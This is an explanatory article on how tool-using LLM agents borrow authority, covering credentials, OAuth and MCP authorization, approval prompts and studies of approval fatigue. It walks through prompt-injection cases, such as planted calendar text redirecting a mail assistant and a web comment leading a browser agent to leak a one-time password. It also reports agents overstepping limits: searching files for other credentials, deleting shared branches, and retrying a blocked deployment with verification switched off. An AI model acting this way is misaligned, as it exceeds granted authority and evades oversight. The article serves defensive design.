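# Permission and approval design for tool-using LLM agents

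## How does an agent come to act with someone else's authority?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in and produces text. It can draft an email but cannot send one on its own. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop. The model picks an operation from a list of available tools, receives the result, and picks the next operation until the task is finished. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, carries out each operation. Developers use agents to edit code, search the web, update records and answer mail, and the number of available tools has grown quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools that appeared between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources.

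An agent needs authority to act, meaning the power to make a service or an operating system carry out an operation. In the simplest arrangement, it borrows that authority from the person it works for. Permission and approval design covers how much authority an agent may borrow, who or what reviews each use of it, and how the agent treats text that outsiders have written.

### One turn of a mail and calendar assistant

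Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, use the example of an assistant that can read and write a user's mail and calendar. The user asks it to "send today's schedule to my boss". The request takes two tool calls, and the turn runs like this:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool, and the user's request, and sends it to the model.
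2. The model returns a tool call, a structured request that names the calendar tool and today's date.
3. The harness calls the calendar service, using the credential that the user granted when connecting the account. The service returns the day's events.
4. The harness appends those events to the conversation and sends all of it back to the model. The model returns another tool call, which names the mail tool, the boss's address and the text of the message.
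5. The harness sends the mail, again with the user's credential, and appends the confirmation. The model now produces a closing message instead of a tool call, and the turn ends.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model receives a tool's description and the result of using it, but never the code behind it. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, where a single turn can contain hundreds of tool calls and the prompt for each new turn includes the history of earlier turns. This matters for security because text that arrives early can influence the model many calls later, until the harness condenses the conversation to save space.

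The user granted this authority by connecting the accounts before making the request, and the harness has held the credential ever since. That credential may well cover the whole mailbox, even though the request concerns only one day and one recipient. Surapani and colleagues point out that the user who asks, the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request can be four separate entities. The mail service can verify only that the credential is valid.

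Outside text enters at step 3. Anyone who can send the user an invitation can put words into the calendar, and anyone with the user's address can put words, images and attachments into the mailbox. According to Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, an attacker might want such an assistant to reveal confidential material from the mailbox, send a message in the user's name asking a colleague to approve something sensitive, or remove an email that the user needed to see. The user has nothing to gain from attacking the assistant, which has only the access that the user already has. Surapani and colleagues note that an inbox is both something the agent needs permission to read and a source of hostile instructions.

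The natural place for a check is between the model's request and the harness's action, which means between steps 2 and 3 and again between steps 4 and 5. The call already contains the operation, the address and the body of the message, but it hasn't been carried out. Surapani and colleagues build their whole review around this point. Checks can also be placed elsewhere, such as on tool results before the model reads them, or inside the mail service. The developer's own application executes most tools, but for a few, such as web search, Anthropic's servers run the loop themselves. Those calls have usually finished before the application receives any record of them, so a check in the developer's harness comes too late.

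### Identity, permission and approval

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may have what it asks for. Saltzer and Schroeder already distinguished the two in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). In the example, the mail service authenticates the request when it verifies the token, and authorizes it when it checks that the token covers sending mail. Neither step establishes whether the user wanted this message to go to this person, so an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for a specific request. Surapani and colleagues analyse this gap using a ranking of everyone whose authority is involved, from the user down to the tool.

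The token in this example is a credential, which is anything that lets its holder act on a service. Keys, passwords and logged-in sessions are also credentials. A credential's scope is the set of operations and objects it covers. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a permission as a particular form of allowed access, such as reading as opposed to writing. Harnesses express permissions as permission rules, which are fixed rules that allow a tool call, deny it or send it for approval.

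Approval is a decision to let a tool call run, made just before it runs by a person, a permission rule or a second model. A scope stays in force from one task to the next, whereas an approval, at least in its strict form, covers one call. An earlier form of the idea appears in the 1975 glossary as a "prescript", a rule that people must follow before they get access. This creates an opportunity for human judgment and so discourages abuse.

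A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or a container enforces on the files, network and processes an agent can reach. In *Sandbox*, part of OpenAI's Codex documentation, these limits are separate from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing them. Users who confuse the two can get a false sense of safety. In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks before its file tools touch anything outside the project folder. Only the approval prompt enforces that boundary, and Anthropic warns in its security documentation that a shell command, once the user approves it, can still write anywhere the user's account can. An operating-system sandbox would restrict the same command even after approval.

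Sandboxes also have gaps. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the built-in shell tool, and tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. If the mail assistant reached its mailbox through MCP, this kind of sandbox would have no effect on step 5.

Untrusted content is text or data that reaches the model from anyone other than the user or operator it acts for. The term describes where content comes from, not its intent, so even a harmless appointment reminder from a dentist is untrusted. A prompt injection occurs when untrusted content causes an agent to act against the wishes of those it works for. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C attributes the weakness to how models work. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, and nothing inside it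 enforces a boundary between instructions and data. Developers can train models to give less weight to instructions in outside text, or mark that text as data, but these measures only make prompt injection less likely to succeed.

### The confused deputy

Programs misused borrowed authority long before language models existed. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler, the program that translates source code into runnable form, recorded usage statistics in a file in its system directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which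 allowed the write because the compiler's licence covered the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could not find a line of code to blame. Barring the compiler from writing to other directories would have broken legitimate uses, and blocking particular file names would have required someone to update the list whenever a sensitive file appeared. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. This is why a program is called a confused deputy when a party without its authority induces it to use that authority on the party's behalf.

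Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. Some applications soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file also kept growing, and the last time Hardy wrote them down, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

Security researchers call the underlying condition ambient authority, which is authority available to everything a program does, not tied to a particular request. The compiler supplied only a file name, and the system looked up what the compiler was allowed to do. An approved shell command in Claude Code also has ambient authority when no sandbox is on.

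Hardy came to favour capabilities as the alternative. Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to the object named on it. With capabilities, the compiler would hold one ticket for the statistics file, and the user would give it another for the debugging output. Each ticket both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it, so a user without a ticket for the billing file has none to give the compiler. For the mail assistant, a general mailbox token is ambient authority. A capability would be more like a ticket to send one message to one address, which the harness issues from the user's request before the model has read any calendar entry.

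Like Hardy's compiler, an agent combines one party's authority with another party's input, but that input can influence an agent more. In Hardy's example, the other party controlled only a file name, and the compiler's code stayed as its programmers had written it. Outside text in an agent's context can change which tool the model picks and what it puts in the call. For this reason, David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". He argues that engineers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only make a language model's confusion rarer and less harmful. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are more hopeful about the system as a whole. They think careful design may be able to secure it even when the model inside it remains vulnerable. Capabilities are useful on either view, since they limit what an agent can reach when the model goes wrong.

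Saltzer and Schroeder's paper also set out eight design principles, and the debate about agents relies heavily on two of them, least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege means that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The assistant would then be allowed only to read one day of the calendar and send one message. Saltzer and Schroeder justified the principle mainly as a way to limit the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when there is no attacker.

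Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation is "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They drew two consequences from it, and agents complicate both. The first is that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The credential at step 5 identifies the user as the source of an email, even though a stranger's invitation may have prompted it. The second is that designers should distrust any shortcut that remembers the result of an earlier check. Claude Code's manual mode offers such a shortcut when it lets the user allow an action from then on instead of approving it once. Saltzer and Schroeder saw a violation of their principles as a symptom of possible trouble and a reason to review the design, since they did not consider the principles absolute rules.

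### Four causes of a harmful action

In Hardy's story, the harm occurs only if someone types the name of the billing file, deliberately or not. An agent can also do harm with no outsider involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a mode in which a second model, the approval classifier, reviews proposed tool calls in place of the person who would otherwise click "approve". It lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The right-hand column applies them to the mail assistant.

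| Cause | What goes wrong | How it could look in the mail example |
|---|---|---|
| Overeagerness | The agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve | It copies the schedule to the boss's whole team |
| Honest mistake | The agent misjudges what its action will affect | It picks a different person with the boss's name from the address book |
| Prompt injection | Planted text redirects the agent to an attacker's task | An invitation leads it to send the schedule to a stranger |
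| Misaligned model | The agent pursues a goal of its own | It sends the schedule to an outside address for a purpose the user does not share |

Anthropic tuned its classifier to catch overeagerness and honest mistakes because it had seen examples of both in internal testing. One agent hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another, told to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster, tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to someone else. Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not then see misaligned models as a problem in practice.

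All four rows of the table end in the same kind of tool call, an email to someone the user did not ask the agent to contact. A check that compares the recipient with the user's request blocks every one of these emails, regardless of why the model made the call. Anthropic writes that "in all four cases, the defense is to block the action." The classifier follows this logic. It receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, while the harness withholds the agent's explanations and the content the agent has read. If an agent reads a file with a planted instruction to upload secret keys and then attempts the upload, the classifier does not receive the file and judges only whether the user asked for anything like that upload.

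An agent needs to know what the user authorized, but requests are often vague. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete them from the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. An agent may also try to get around a refusal. In another example, a safety check stopped a deployment command, and the agent retried with verification switched off.

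A check also works only where the harm is visible in the call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a version of the assistant that fixes both tool calls and the boss's address before it reads any calendar data. Planted text in the calendar can no longer add a call or change the recipient, but it can still alter the body of the email. A check on the operation and recipient would pass the message, because the user asked for both. To catch the change, a reviewer would have to compare the message with the real schedule, but the assistant's only source for the schedule is the calendar containing the planted text.

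## Whose credentials should an agent use, and how broad should they be?

A check on the recipient would not stop the altered schedule email, and other checks have gaps too. When checks fail, the credential used for the call limits how much harm a misled agent can do. The mail and calendar assistant's harness could use the user's signed-in browser session, a long-lived key to the user's account, the assistant's own account, or a short-lived token for each task.

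An outsider can exploit any of these credentials by steering the agent that uses it, or can try to obtain the credential and use it without the agent. The harness normally keeps credentials out of the model's context, but an agent that can run shell commands may be able to read the files that contain them.

### From a whole session to a single task

A browser agent can take over the user's session, the cookies and other browser state that keep the user signed in. This needs no setup and works even on sites without an API. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, points out that websites receive every request from such an agent as a request from the user. An outsider who misled the agent with a planted calendar entry could have it do whatever the user can do by clicking. It might search years of mail, write to anyone in the user's name, or set up a rule that forwards new messages. The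 session also gives the agent access to every other site where the user is signed in. Hossen cites a disclosed case in which a user asked a commercial browser agent to summarize a public page, and a comment on that page led the agent to read a one-time password in the user's mailbox and post it back.

A static API key is a fixed secret that a program sends with each request. According to Surapani and colleagues, such keys usually cover a whole endpoint or account, and people revoke them by hand and irregularly. Anyone who has a key can use it, so the service cannot distinguish the intended agent from an attacker. With a mailbox key, a misled assistant could expose the same mail as with a session, but not the user's other sites. A leaked key would be worse, because whoever obtained it could read new mail from their own computer, without the assistant, until somebody noticed and revoked the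 key.

The assistant could instead have its own account, as a human secretary does. The user would share the calendar with that account and let it send mail on their behalf. An outsider who misled the assistant could reach only what the user had shared, and the service's log would separate the assistant's actions from the user's. The user could also suspend the assistant without changing their own password. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), a summary of responses to the US standards agency NIST, lists Okta, Twilio and Cloudflare among the supporters of separate agent identities. Each identity would have verifiable credentials, scoped authorization and revocation at machine speed.

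Giving an agent its own identity doesn't necessarily narrow its access. Suppose one assistant account serves a whole office and can open everyone's calendar. The calendar service can verify the account but not which employee's request prompted a call, so an invitation to one employee might expose a colleague's appointments. Access can also grow after approval. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent that is approved to read a calendar and later gains access to email, files or payments because its list of tools has changed, with no new code deployed. They recommend a fresh approval or a new scope whenever the tools change.

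The narrowest arrangement is a token that covers one task and expires soon afterwards. For the schedule request, it would permit reading today's calendar and sending one message to the boss. Planted text could still distort that message, but the agent couldn't read older mail or message anyone else, and a stolen token would soon be useless. Issuing authority only when an action requires it is called just-in-time provisioning. It has a bootstrap problem, because an agent needs some credential to request one. Surapani and colleagues solve this by separating identity from authority. A basic credential identifies only the software making the request. The system then evaluates the user, the policy and the proposed call before it issues a token that permits the action.

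### Delegated access step by step

OAuth is the usual means of giving a program limited access to an account without giving it the password. It separates the service that holds the data from an authorization server, which asks for the user's consent and issues tokens. MCP builds on a draft of OAuth 2.1. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), connecting the assistant to a mail server would work like this:

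1. The harness contacts the mail server without a token. The server refuses, points to its authorization server, and may list the scopes that the request needs.
2. The harness opens the user's browser at the authorization server. Its request names the scopes it wants and the server where it intends to use the token.
3. The user signs in and sees a consent screen with the requested scopes, such as reading the calendar and sending mail. The user approves.
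4. The authorization server sends the browser back to the harness with a temporary code, which the harness exchanges for an access token. It also proves, with a secret it created before opening the browser, that it is the program that started the process.
5. The harness attaches the token to every request. The mail server checks that the token is valid, meant for this server and broad enough for the operation.
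6. If a later operation needs more, the mail server refuses it and names the scopes required. The harness can then send the user back to the consent screen.

The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the harness can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. The permission can therefore last for months, even if each access token expires after an hour.

Scope limits which operations a token permits, expiry limits how long it works, and audience restriction limits where it works. Expiry and audience restriction help mainly against theft, because a thief has less time to use a short-lived token and cannot use a calendar token at the user's bank. They do much less against a misled assistant, which uses a valid token at the server it was issued for, so only the scope is likely to stop it.

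Scopes are coarse, though. Surapani and colleagues note that a scope such as "email.send" doesn't specify a recipient, limit the content or refer to the task. Rich Authorization Requests, an extension, lets a program request permission for a specific transaction, with structured details. Surapani and colleagues think the harder problem is translating a request like "triage these tickets" into limits that a machine can check. They call the result an authorization envelope, which would list the permitted operations, objects and recipients, the time window, and how far an agent may delegate the task. PAuth, a system they review, derives such limits from the user's wording, but that wording can be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may cover more than the user intended.

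The user also approves the scopes before the agent has read anything, when nobody can list the calls it will make. Hossen adds that a browser agent in a signed-in session can itself press the button on a consent screen, granting access the user never asked for.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, is the fifth release of the specification, and the protocol's development kits are downloaded more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The specification's authorization rules include both obligations ("must") and recommendations ("should"). Several of the rules below come from the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

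| Rule | Force | Effect on the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| The harness names the server where it will use the token | Must | The authorization server can tie the token to the mail server |
| A server accepts only tokens meant for it | Must | A token for another service does not open the mailbox |
| A server does not pass the harness's token on to another service | Must | Each service in a chain receives its own token |
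| The harness requests only the scopes it needs | Should | A request to read the calendar need not include deleting mail |
| The authorization server issues short-lived access tokens | Should | A leaked token soon stops working |
| An implementation supports authorization | Optional | Some servers may not check tokens at all |

The protocol has strict rules about where a token works and looser rules about how much it covers and how long it lasts. The same revision extends the strict rules to the credentials a harness uses to identify itself. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) list of changes, a harness must not reuse these credentials with a different authorization server.

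The Model Context Protocol (MCP) ban on passing tokens through applies to servers that stand between an agent and another service. Suppose the assistant reaches its mailbox through an MCP server, which calls the mail provider. The server must obtain a separate token from the provider's authorization server, even though forwarding the assistant's token unchanged would be simpler. MCP's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons. Forwarded tokens can bypass rate limits and monitoring that depend on a token's intended audience. The provider's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes incidents harder to investigate. And if several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can enter the others.

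The same guidance describes a confused deputy problem that can occur without a language model. An MCP server may present a single identity to the mail provider on behalf of every program that connects to it. If the provider has a record of the user consenting to that identity, it may skip the consent screen when an attacker's program connects through the same server. Such servers must therefore obtain consent for each program separately. Saltzer and Schroeder were already wary of relying on remembered checks like this one in 1975.

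The protocol's rules on scopes give more weight to convenience. If the mail server's refusal lists no scopes, the harness should request every scope that the server advertises. Model Context Protocol justifies this by saying that a general-purpose harness rarely knows enough to choose, and that the user and the authorization server can still settle the permissions during consent. This justification depends on servers advertising only a minimal set of scopes, but advertising all possible scopes is the first common mistake listed in the guidance.

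Scopes also accumulate. When an operation needs an extra scope, the harness should request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one, to keep its earlier permissions. As a result, an assistant that once needed to delete a message would keep requesting delete permission.

An MCP server that communicates with the harness through the STDIO transport, which passes data directly between programs on one machine, should take its credentials from its environment instead of following the OAuth process. Those credentials can still be static keys. The Model Context Protocol blog announces a stable extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, that lets an organization grant access centrally through its identity provider. Employees are connected to their servers at first login and don't go through OAuth for each application.

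### Why authority should narrow as agents pass it on

An employer that connects its employees' accounts exercises authority over the agent alongside the person using it. Surapani and colleagues sort everyone involved into a principal hierarchy, where a principal is any entity whose authority, identity, obligations or accountability matter to a tool call. It has five layers:

- The user starts the task and is the source of legitimate authority.
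- The operator deploys the agent, chooses its tools and sets policies, and may prohibit something that the user asks for.
- The orchestrator is the agent that interprets the task and divides it up.
- Sub-agents receive parts of the task from the orchestrator.
- Tool endpoints, such as the mail service, carry out the operations.

The hierarchy ranks authority, but information doesn't only move along it, so Surapani and colleagues keep two graphs. The delegation graph records who holds authority and who passed it to whom. In the mail example, it leads from the user through the operator and the assistant to the mail service. The provenance graph records where content came from and where it can go. It might lead from a stranger's invitation to the calendar, then into the assistant's context and an outgoing email.

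The calendar is in both graphs, and Surapani and colleagues argue that a decision about a tool call has to combine the two. The decision depends on delegation, which is how much authority the agent has for the call, and on provenance, which is whether the text behind the call came from someone with a right to use that authority. A token check covers only delegation, so it would let the agent send an email to an address taken from a stranger's calendar invitation.

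According to Surapani and colleagues, authority in a well-designed system only narrows as it moves through the delegation graph, a property they call attenuation. If S₀ is the set of actions the user permitted, and every principal passes on only a subset of what it received, then S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ … ⊇ Sₙ. The last agent therefore cannot act outside S₀, no matter how long the chain is or what any agent in it has read.

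Suppose a user asks an orchestrator to summarize invoices from an inbox, and one message contains a request for a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent but doesn't pass along the read-only restriction. The sub-agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service authenticates the caller, but it cannot determine that a stranger's email caused the call. If the sub-agent had received only the orchestrator's permission to read, the payment would have failed.

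Some tokens, such as macaroons, make narrowing easy because a holder can add conditions on who may use them and how, where and when. An orchestrator could add limits on recipients and time before handing a macaroon to a sub-agent. However, the receiving service must be able to interpret each condition, and a mail service can't enforce a limit on recipients that it can't interpret. A newer proposal, Invocation-Bound Capability Tokens, also keeps evidence of how each token in a chain derives from the previous one. Surapani and colleagues caution that agreement on narrowing at every step comes from a few early sources and isn't yet a settled consensus.

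Attenuation also cannot fix an initial grant that was too broad. If S₀ is the whole mailbox, every agent in the chain may legitimately receive the whole mailbox. Similarly, a token can remain valid after the schedule has gone to the boss and the assistant no longer has any reason to hold it.

Even narrow permissions can be dangerous in combination. Reading the calendar and sending mail are both ordinary permissions, but together they let an agent email private appointments to a stranger. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that least privilege misses such risks when reviewers examine one permission at a time. An agent with no access to sensitive data may also still be able to approve someone else's access to it.

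Parisel's remedy is to assess each agent together with the agents it can influence. The method links two agents if their permissions span enough of the organization and either one can write to something the other reads or they can exchange messages. To measure that span, Parisel arranges the organization's units and resources in a tree. Two resources whose nearest common unit is at depth D have a distance of 2^−(2D+1), which is 1/2 if they share only the company as a whole (D = 0) and 1/8 if they share a department (D = 1). Sensitive resources can increase the distance by up to a factor of two, and the organization chooses the threshold for a link.

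An agent's "effective autonomy" then includes the permissions of every agent it can reach through such links. A room-booking agent that writes to the calendar could be counted as able to influence outgoing mail, because the mail assistant reads that calendar. The method is meant for screening, since a link shows only that influence is possible. Parisel demonstrates it on an illustrative company, so there is no evidence yet of how many false alarms it would raise in a real one.

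### When narrow credentials get in the way

Any restriction will eventually block something the user wanted, and agents don't always stop when that happens. In one of the internal incidents Anthropic describes, an agent that hit a login error searched environment variables and configuration files for other credentials. Under MCP, many local servers are also meant to read their credentials from the environment. Anthropic's approval classifier blocks such searches because a token found this way could be meant for a different task. Without this block, the agent effectively has the authority of every credential it can reach, so a token limited to one day of the calendar restricts very little if a readable file contains a key to the whole account.

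Anthropic's incident log also includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token to an internal computing cluster. Anthropic attributes this to overeagerness, not to an attacker. Still, anyone who could read the token on the cluster could have used it, and the possible damage would have depended on what it allowed and how long it remained valid. In both incidents, narrow credentials would have helped only if the agent had been unable to reach the broad ones.

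The main practical objection to narrow credentials is that many systems don't offer them. NIST writes that moving to modern authorization protocols "doesn't automatically solve the problem" of overly broad access, and that identity specialists have always struggled to put least privilege into practice. But it also says organizations can already issue dynamic, tightly scoped tokens with a restricted audience. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, says in its response to NIST that agents need fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. For example, according to Surapani and colleagues, the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft let customers restrict an agent to certain groups of actions, tools or roles, but the agent's credential does not encode which user request justifies a call.

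NIST's work on agents is still at an early stage. In February 2026, its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asking whether the data that identify an agent should be fixed or last only for a task, what counts as strong authentication for an agent, and how to issue, update and revoke its keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the description of an Identiverse conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "super intelligence"), still describes a potential project and invites comments.

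In the meantime, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines in September on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. It has also begun a series of posts on agent identity, with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) in August and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) in October.

Where narrow scopes exist, they take up users' time and try their patience. If a server reveals missing scopes one at a time, the user has to go through authorization repeatedly for a single operation, so Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers should name all the scopes an operation needs at once. To reduce interruptions further, the MCP guidance recommends adding related scopes that people commonly use together, but it warns against bundling unrelated ones for this purpose. Broad requests also try users' patience, and users tend to decline consent screens with long lists of permissions.

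Surapani and colleagues expect that asking people to reauthorize too often will lead them to grant broad permissions that the system remembers. They also warn that burdensome registration encourages "shadow agents", unregistered agents that may run on shared keys. In their view, the approved way of getting a credential has to be easier than the workaround. The field has no agreed test for whether a least-privilege mechanism balances security and usability well. Surapani and colleagues propose measuring wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as prevented attacks.

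Their own compromise sets the controls according to risk. For low-risk reading, such as opening today's calendar, an agent would carry a narrow token and the system would log its use. For medium-risk operations, the server would check both the agent and the user's context at the time of access. A person would have to approve external messages, payments, deletions and changes to permissions.

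## Does asking a person to approve each action protect them?

For payments, deletions and external messages, Surapani and colleagues rely on a person to catch unwanted actions that a narrow token still allows. A prompt before each action is meant to give that person a chance to stop it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways for people to control agents, and runtime approval is the only category in it that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a human. Some frameworks, such as LangChain, also let the person edit the call before approving it.

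In the mail example, an approval prompt just before step 5 would show the boss's address and the text of the schedule. A user who reads it would probably notice if the address were a stranger's, but could easily miss a change that planted text had made to the schedule.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, argue that a reviewer needs to know what the user originally allowed, exactly what is about to happen, and how the earlier steps connect the two. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the auditor that report. The user has already approved the auditor as a recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so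 the user cannot tell from the approval request that the email breaks their instruction.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much adding the missing information helps. They divided 80 unpaid volunteers into four groups and showed each group a different kind of approval prompt. Each person answered 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
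|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding information. The last two prompts contained the same facts, and the difference between them could be chance. After adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Even with the summary, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

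Fuller prompts also take longer to read. A single Codex turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and at 33 seconds per prompt, a hundred prompts would take the user 55 minutes. Users may want even more information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study based on interviews and a survey, found that software practitioners also cared about whether they could undo an action and work out afterwards what had happened.

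### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a much larger experiment with 1,053 paid testers. A research vendor recruited them for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm. Anthropic compared the testers with its approval classifier on the same commands.

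In 1,053 sessions, the testers caught the dangerous command in 143 (13.6%), and the classifier caught it in 937 (89%). The classifier alone caught it in 800 sessions, and the testers alone caught it in 6. By subtraction, both caught it in 137 sessions and both missed it in 110.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
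| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The table also suggests that people would have been a weak backup to the classifier in this experiment. If testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. That 5% is six commands, too few for a precise estimate.

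Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester encountered only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people and can't show whether individuals got worse. People who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts. Still, this drop would be expected if repeated prompts wear down attention.

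The testers had less reason to be careful than developers working on their own projects. The code wasn't theirs, they would have lost nothing if a file had been destroyed, and they may have assumed the test environment was safe. Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the figures to support making the classifier the default. The figures cover only dangerous commands. A reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also need to count the harmless commands each side blocked.

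Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which kind of review to use, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and habits. The percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

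In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant requests to click "OK" will not produce safe behaviour. But he points out that the classifier would still have missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection. Anthropic itself wrote in March that the classifier was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

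People did much better in two smaller experiments. With the most basic prompt, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 everyday actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging from Yan's figures, participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the overreach, slightly more than a model reviewing the same actions.

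The experiments differ in their tasks, participants and definitions of a bad action, so no single cause can explain the gap, but the frequency of bad requests probably matters. Half of the requests were bad in one of the smaller experiments and more than a third in the other, whereas Anthropic's testers encountered only one bad request in a whole session. Real agents are probably closer to Anthropic's setup, since most of what they propose is harmless. People may be fairly good at judging requests when they expect problems, but much worse once they have learned not to expect any.

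### What a 97% approval rate can mean

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%. Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users approve reflexively, though it adds that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It can't easily count how often users approved a prompt they should have refused.

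The approval rate alone does not show whether a user is careful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are dangerous. A careful user refuses all 10, along with 20 harmless requests that looked odd or were not needed. A careless user refuses 1 dangerous request and 29 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Researchers need to know which requests were dangerous to measure attention, so the experiment with the testers is better evidence than the usage data.

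The rise from 93% to 97% over five months is hard to interpret for similar reasons. Users may have become less attentive, but the agents may also have improved, and the mix of users and requests may have changed.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinize plans more closely. The difference could also arise because a plan describes a whole approach before the work starts, which gives people more to disagree with. Someone who rejects a plan may simply want a different approach.

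A survey of 203 developers supports this second explanation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked them why they step in while a coding agent is working. The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. Plans make the first three problems easier to notice, while a permission prompt for one command mostly concerns the fourth.

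Approval rates also leave out people who have stopped answering prompts, by switching them off or writing broad rules that allow whole classes of commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. Automatic approval contributed to the problem in 80 of them, and some users had turned it on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm, but they suggest that frequent prompts can lead people to give up the protection altogether.

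### Why careful people still approve quickly

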